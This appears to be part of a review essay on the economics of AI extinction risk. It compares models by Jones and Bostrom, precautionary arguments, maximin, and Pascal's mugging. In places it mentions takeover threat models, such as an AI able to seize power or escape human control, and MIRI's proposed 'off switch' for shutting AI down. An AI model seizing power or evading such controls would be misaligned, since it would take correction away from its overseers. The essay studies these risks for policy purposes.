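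When society does start using the AI, how long it should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, with consumption growing 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction reaching one in three. If γ is 2, well-being cannot rise above a certain level, however much consumption grows. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with an accumulated extinction risk of 4%.

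Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk. With γ at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% in return for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. The limit on how much utility people can get from consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life, so longer lives can justify a greater risk of death than extra consumption can.

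Both models leave out safety work. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extends the model and finds that the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy can also grow without AI.

### How much of GDP to spend on safety

Jones later took it for granted that AI will arrive and asked how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. The central equation is

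s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

The left side is the share of GDP spent on safety, s, divided by the share left for consumption. On the right, η is the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, δ is that risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones gets a V of about 180 by dividing a $10 million value of life by annual consumption of $56,000. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the right side is 1.8%.

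In Jones's full model, the risk is 1% over ten years and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3%, and counting one future generation as large as the present population raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very small or hard to reduce.

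The larger figures are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at that value. The mismatch seems to arise because the model counts only one year of lost consumption for ten years of spending. If all ten years are counted, even the first dollar of spending costs more than it is worth at Jones's baseline figures. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is probably much too high as well.

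The simple equation is more plausible if its 1.8% refers to a single year's GDP. That would be about $500 billion, or $50 billion a year for a decade, which is still an enormous increase in spending. But the result depends on η, and Jones offers 0.01 only as a plausible guess. Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic, expecting $400 billion to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same sum would lower AI risk by about 0.005 points. The estimates differ partly because Shulman and Thornley's program also covers pandemics and nuclear war, which people know more about preventing.

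### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence that shared human goals to prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging.

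The simplest version of his model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, they would have about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Under Bostrom's assumptions, discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit to about 44%, because the distant centuries then count for little.

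Life expectancy is an average, and maximizing it can justify outcomes few people would accept. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would pass the test, because the survivors would live so long. Most people also care about things the average leaves out, such as whether their grandchildren will be born. Bostrom's later versions allow for people valuing each extra year less than the one before, which makes waiting somewhat more attractive. They still exclude future generations, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, who wants a halt to AI development, nonetheless described the paper in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

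The more useful version of the model allows for delay. Safety work lowers the risk at a rate r, while people go on dying of other causes at an annual rate m₀, which a successful launch would reduce to m₁. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400 to match the two life expectancies. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is 19%. If safety work removes half each year, the best wait is 3.9 years and the risk at launch is about 3%. If it removes only a hundredth, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting would save too few people. With a 3% discount rate, the best wait in that last case is 29 years.

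Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait, because it uses a constant death rate and most people now alive will die decades from now. Its annual rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. With the actual death rate, and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, instead of 19%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so more people would die during a longer wait than the current rate implies.

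Bostrom also finds that in many of his scenarios, the best policy is to build superintelligence quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before deploying it widely. During the pause, researchers could test the system itself, rather than the weaker models available earlier, and use it to help with safety work. He therefore expects the risk to fall quickly for a year or so and then more slowly.

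Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Much like Hanson, he worries that an international ban could become permanent or require a dangerous amount of power to enforce. He adds that computer chips would keep improving during a ban, so AI progress might be explosive once it ended. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but he does not estimate how likely any of them is.

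### Why the models disagree

The models can lead to opposite recommendations about the same risk. The table assumes a 10% chance of extinction. The first two rows use Jones's model of a single gamble, with γ = 2. The other rows use Bostrom's formula without discounting.

| Model | Assumption | Best choice at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | AI brings 10% growth but no longer lives | Never deploy |
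| Jones | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | Deploy |
| Bostrom | Safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year | Launch now |
| Bostrom | Safety work removes 50% of the remaining risk each year | Wait about 19 months |
| Bostrom, with the actual death rate | Safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year | Wait about four and a half years |

The result depends most on whether AI would extend people's lives. If it wouldn't, its main benefit is more consumption, and people in rich countries should not risk their lives for much more of that. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, and the old and sick have less time to wait for a cure, so the result varies from person to person even when the calculation includes only people alive today.

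Counting future generations usually favors caution. If they matter as much as people alive today, a delay of some decades is a small loss compared with losing them all, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile on this view. Jones finds an exception when he gives the future much more weight and assumes AI halves the death rate. The acceptable risk then rises above 90%, because future people would live longer too. But society in that model must accept the risk now or give up the longer lives forever. If it could wait for a safer version, a society that cared so much about the future would have a strong reason to wait.

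Discounting doesn't always favor the same policy either. In Bostrom's model, it favors delay when the main benefit is centuries of extra life, because most of those years are far away. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favor an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

The case for spending on safety holds despite most of these disagreements. If the starting risk is 50% and more money could raise the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 50%, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model would shorten by more than five years and the launch would be much safer. People who want superintelligence soon would benefit as much as people who fear it. Whether money can speed up safety work that much is an empirical question, but all of these models rely on assumptions about it.

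## Whether irreversible catastrophe justifies more precaution than cost–benefit analysis

Many campaigners think that no calculation can guide a decision that might end humanity, because nobody could correct a mistake and nobody knows the odds. Cost–benefit analysis can already allow for the sound part of their argument. The rest depends either on a rule for choosing without probabilities, which fits AI only partly, or on a moral objection to gambling with other people's lives.

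### The argument from irreversibility

The case for more precaution starts from the fact that nobody recovers from extinction. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out that engineers get AI to behave by trial and error, which fails if one of the errors kills everyone. Testing weaker models first doesn't solve this, because an AI that cannot seize power is in a different position from one that can. MIRI compares relying on such tests to handing someone great power after watching them play a board game. People might also survive but be unable to correct the mistake. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

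The second premise is that nobody knows the probability well enough to calculate with it. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

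The third premise is that waiting keeps options open. People can still build superintelligence after a delay, but they cannot undo a launch that goes wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need a special rule for irreversible catastrophe to justify halting AI development. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene, and at that level most cost–benefit calculations already favor a halt. The argument for extra precaution matters more to people who think the risk is small or unknown.

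In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a precautionary ban on developing superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* says the ban should stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon among the first signatories. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a forum post about the launch, the organizers' polling found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

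Neither condition refers to the losses from delay. Scientists might agree that the risk had fallen to 1% and still disagree about whether that was safe. Someone would then have to decide how much risk the benefits were worth.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a new technology has a 95% chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 5% chance of being dangerous and doing damage worth 1,000. Launching it now has an expected value of 45. If a delay would reduce the benefits to 90 but reveal whether the technology is safe, waiting and then launching only if it is safe has an expected value of 85.5. The difference of 40.5 is the option value of waiting, which an ordinary cost–benefit analysis can include.

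If people learn nothing from the delay and launch anyway, the expected value is only 35.5, so they would have done better to launch at once. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only if people use the time to learn something or make the technology safer. Hanson expects them to learn little during a pause. MIRI's position also makes this condition hard to meet, because if tests on weak models reveal little about superintelligence, years of such tests will not help much either. Researchers would instead have to develop a theory that works the first time. MIRI accepts this and thinks it could take several generations of researchers. Many people alive today would die during such a wait, and those deaths would also be irreversible.

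Opponents of regulation can also appeal to option value by proposing to wait for more evidence before passing laws. Sunstein notes that until 2023, official guidance let US agencies consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, though it warned that delay has costs. But because a legislature can repeal a law and nobody can reverse extinction, option value favors regulating early unless the law is likely to become permanent.

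MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking AI hardware, confining advanced work to monitored sites and agreeing on who could order a shutdown. This proposal has obvious option value, and it would also help with smaller accidents, such as AI systems flooding the internet with traffic. The blog Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly supports the off switch but disagrees somewhat with a long halt. People can want the ability to stop even if they disagree about the risk, although MIRI thinks governments would have to use it soon because nobody can predict the point of no return.

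### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities, under which people pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, gave the example of a choice between an offer that brings either $100 or being shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would be wise to take the second offer.

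The example works because an extra $50 hardly matters to someone who might get shot. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was most plausible when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could turn out intolerably badly. Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle, adding that the threat must be realistic.

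Extinction is intolerable, but most people also care about the gains from AI. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary improvements in wealth, health and safety. Supporters of a temporary ban can answer that it would only postpone these improvements. That is a good answer for people born later, but a patient with a terminal illness may die before AI can help them.

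Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic also reintroduces probability, since calling a threat unrealistic means judging it very unlikely. Without that requirement, maximin gives no reason to prefer halting AI development to continuing it, because both could end in extinction. After a halt, for example, extinction could come from an engineered pandemic that AI would have helped to stop.

Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, made a similar objection to precaution in general. Because there are risks on all sides, taking precautions against all of them would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". This objection defeats a principle that applies to every conceivable harm, but not a narrower one under which regulators guard against credible catastrophes and compare the dangers of acting with those of not acting.

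Sunstein himself has defended a narrower principle. *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule a generally terrible idea for regulation but describes four situations where it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either likely enough or bad enough that conventional cost–benefit analysis may favor eliminating it anyway. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and fat tails, where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. In 2024 he added that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case, the options offer similar gains and following the rule sacrifices little. He also urged regulators to consider "miracles", the extreme benefits a new technology might bring. Even so, he concluded that strong protective measures against AI are reasonable if the threat of catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

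Sunstein thinks people are rarely completely ignorant of a risk. They can usually give a range and check whether a policy passes a cost–benefit test at every point in it. Suppose we know only that the risk of extinction from AI is between 1% and 20%, and that a safety program would remove a tenth of it. The program would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which was worth $3.3 trillion to Americans in the earlier example. If it cost less than that, it would be worth funding at any point in the range. The same range would not settle whether to give up advanced AI permanently. In Jones's model of a single gamble, 10% growth without longer lives justified a risk of up to 4.9%, and the true risk could be above or below that.

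### Refusing to impose the risk at any price

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers compare several courses AI development could take and conclude that all except an off switch and a halt appear to carry "an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm". They could mean that the risk is too high for the expected benefits, or that no benefit could justify it. Only the second view goes beyond cost–benefit analysis, and it comes closest to what Hanson means by treating something as sacred. MIRI probably holds the first, since it would end the halt once people could make superintelligence safe.

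Taken literally, the absolute view would forbid biological research, nuclear deterrence and even a halt to AI, because each carries some chance of extinction, however small. A threshold for acceptable risk would avoid this problem, but whoever sets it must explain why a risk of one in a million is tolerable and one in a hundred is not. That is hard to do without considering what people would give up to avoid the risk.

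An objection based on consent is more persuasive. A few companies would expose eight billion people to a risk of death, and most of them have no say. Cost–benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, so a gamble can pass even if most of the people exposed to it would refuse it. The Statement's demand for public buy-in addresses this objection, unlike a lower estimate of the risk. But requiring consent need not lead to a ban. A well-informed public might accept some risk in return for cures, and the people who need those cures have not consented to a delay either.

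### When the possible loss is enormous

Cost–benefit analysis might also fail because the loss is so large. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that this could happen with climate change, in what he called the dismal theorem. With an ordinary bell curve, extreme outcomes are so improbable that they add little to the expected loss. But people with limited data don't know how wide the curve is, and allowing for that uncertainty gives it a fatter tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are more probable.

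Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 trillion, and each loss ten times larger is half as likely. The first loss adds $0.1 trillion to the expected total, the second adds $0.5 trillion and the third adds $2.5 trillion, so the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. Weitzman's proof combined a fat tail with the common assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach having nothing. Together, these imply that society should give up an unlimited amount today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. Capping the possible loss avoids it, but the answer then depends heavily on the size of the cap.

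The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and the value of consumption rises steeply enough as people approach ruin. A society with such preferences would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, but real societies do not do this for asteroids or other remote dangers.

For extinction, Nordhaus's argument is stronger than Weitzman's. Extinction would kill a finite number of people, so if each of them puts a finite value on their life, their combined loss is finite. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them is worth $80 million. Weitzman is still right on a more modest point, that when there are no data on the worst outcomes, the result depends on what the analyst assumes about them.

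The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh reached a similar position in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He measured social welfare as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the well-being people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and E is the expected value. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers consumption for a few years, while extinction sets S_t to 0 forever. Leigh said that Knightian uncertainty makes expected values harder to apply, but warned that abandoning cost–benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to assess the size of the loss. He wants governments to ask how a new technology would affect the risk of extinction as well as jobs and growth.

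Leigh also argued that uncertainty is a reason to do more to prevent extinction, because nobody gets to learn from the failure. This doesn't follow from his formula alone, because an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19% gives the same expected loss as a known risk of 10%. Uncertainty justifies extra precaution if there are dangers that nobody has thought of, which Leigh considers likely, or if people can find out more before they commit themselves.

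AI is one of several possible catastrophes, and *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that governments cannot evaluate large catastrophes one at a time. In its simplest example, two disasters will each halve future consumption, and averting either one costs 35% of consumption now and later. People would be willing to pay 40% to avert one of them, so each project passes a cost–benefit test on its own. But society does best by averting only one, because after paying for the first, people would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to avert the second, which is less than it costs.

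The example also shows that one danger can make removing another more valuable. People would pay 33% to avert a disaster if it were the only one, but 40% if the other were also coming, because the poorer they expect to be, the more they value what remains. The effect can reverse with extinction, because preventing an AI catastrophe achieves less if a pandemic is going to kill everyone anyway.

This result matters little for a safety program that costs a few billion dollars, because such a program leaves total consumption almost unchanged. It matters much more for a long halt to AI, and for maximin. Sunstein imagines a society facing dozens of possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily to eliminate each one, it could run out of money for less extreme but almost certain dangers.

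### Who should have to prove what

Legal debates about precaution are largely about who bears the burden of proof. The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed in 2024 that high-risk AI systems be unlawful by default until their developers justify them. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long opposed the precautionary principle, argued in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should generally allow new technologies and deal with problems as they come up, unless someone makes a compelling case that a technology will do serious harm.

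Both sides can cite historical examples. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people favor precaution partly because governments have often ignored early warnings and allowed preventable harm. Asbestos is a familiar case. Supporters of innovation can point to technologies that people feared and later valued. Like Hanson's historical record, these examples are a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

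Thierer's default makes sense when harms are limited and courts can compensate the victims. Malgieri and Pasquale focus mainly on harms such as discrimination and manipulation, which courts can often address afterwards. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to put the burden of proof on the few developers whose models might escape human control than on everyone who sells a hiring tool. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a higher standard than a license would, because a regulator can approve a product even if many scientists still object.

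So far, governments have mostly let companies release models before imposing any restrictions. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) draws on a survey that closed shortly before the suspension. The median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

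### Pascal's mugging

Critics of work on existential risk sometimes compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment from Yudkowsky (2007). A stranger threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the number of victims is large enough, even a tiny chance that the threat is real gives paying a higher expected value than refusing. Most people think paying would be absurd, so it seems wrong to always choose the option with the highest expected value.

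Longtermist arguments can have the same structure. Leigh cites an estimate that for every person born so far, a billion billion more could live in the future. About 100 billion people have been born, so the estimate implies 10²⁹ future people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then save a billion lives in expectation, which would seem to justify almost any sacrifice. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction is worth practically nothing. Leaving future people out of the calculation, as Shulman and Thornley do in their main argument, therefore avoids the problem.

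Safety advocates usually answer that the probabilities are not tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a forum post, points out that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, and expert estimates for AI are far higher than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more relevant to expected value if each answer deserves equal weight, but a minority of very high answers can pull it up.

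In a more recent survey, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a broader category than extinction.

| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

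In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even the lowest figure in the table is 800 times one in a million, although the chance of extinction must be lower than the chance of a catastrophe defined this broadly.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, replies that such extinction probabilities are hunches expressed as percentages. Weather forecasters have physics and centuries of records, but AI has never caused an extinction, so nobody can check a forecast of one against past cases. In a 2022 exercise with 169 participants, estimates of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. Shendruk argues that because the individual estimates are baseless, their median is too.

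Agreement among forecasters would not necessarily make their estimates more reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 AI models. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. But the models learned from much of the same human writing, so they may be repeating a common figure rather than arriving at it independently.

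Shendruk's criticism is a good reason to distrust a policy that depends on the risk being 10% rather than 3%, but not to treat the risk as zero. If experts have no basis for saying 10%, nobody has a basis for saying one in a billion either, and the choice has to be made without known probabilities, a situation called Knightian uncertainty. MIRI warns against the opposite mistake of treating ignorance as a 50% chance, since a lottery ticket either wins or loses but the odds are not even.

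### The size of the reduction

Even when the risk of catastrophe is high, an action meant to prevent it can be a Pascal's mugging if it barely reduces that risk. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates this with a coin that God will toss at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the chance that the stranger can change the result is minuscule.

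Thornley thinks people who work on AI safety still have a high enough chance of making a difference, partly because most of them are only a few acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. A reader of *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* adds that many small actions can add up to a significant change. But safety work can backfire. If a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 125,000 chance of causing one, it reduces the risk by only 1 in 500,000 on net.

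Governments can change the risk by much more than one person can. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of the people alive today in expectation. That would justify a serious effort without appealing to astronomical numbers, if the one-in-a-million estimate were credible. The reduction from safety research depends on whether more money leads to methods that work on the most powerful models. The reduction from a halt depends on whether governments can enforce it, what researchers achieve while it lasts and who builds superintelligence when it ends. Someone could accept MIRI's estimate of the danger and still reject the halt it proposes, if they thought careful developers would comply and reckless ones would carry on in secret.
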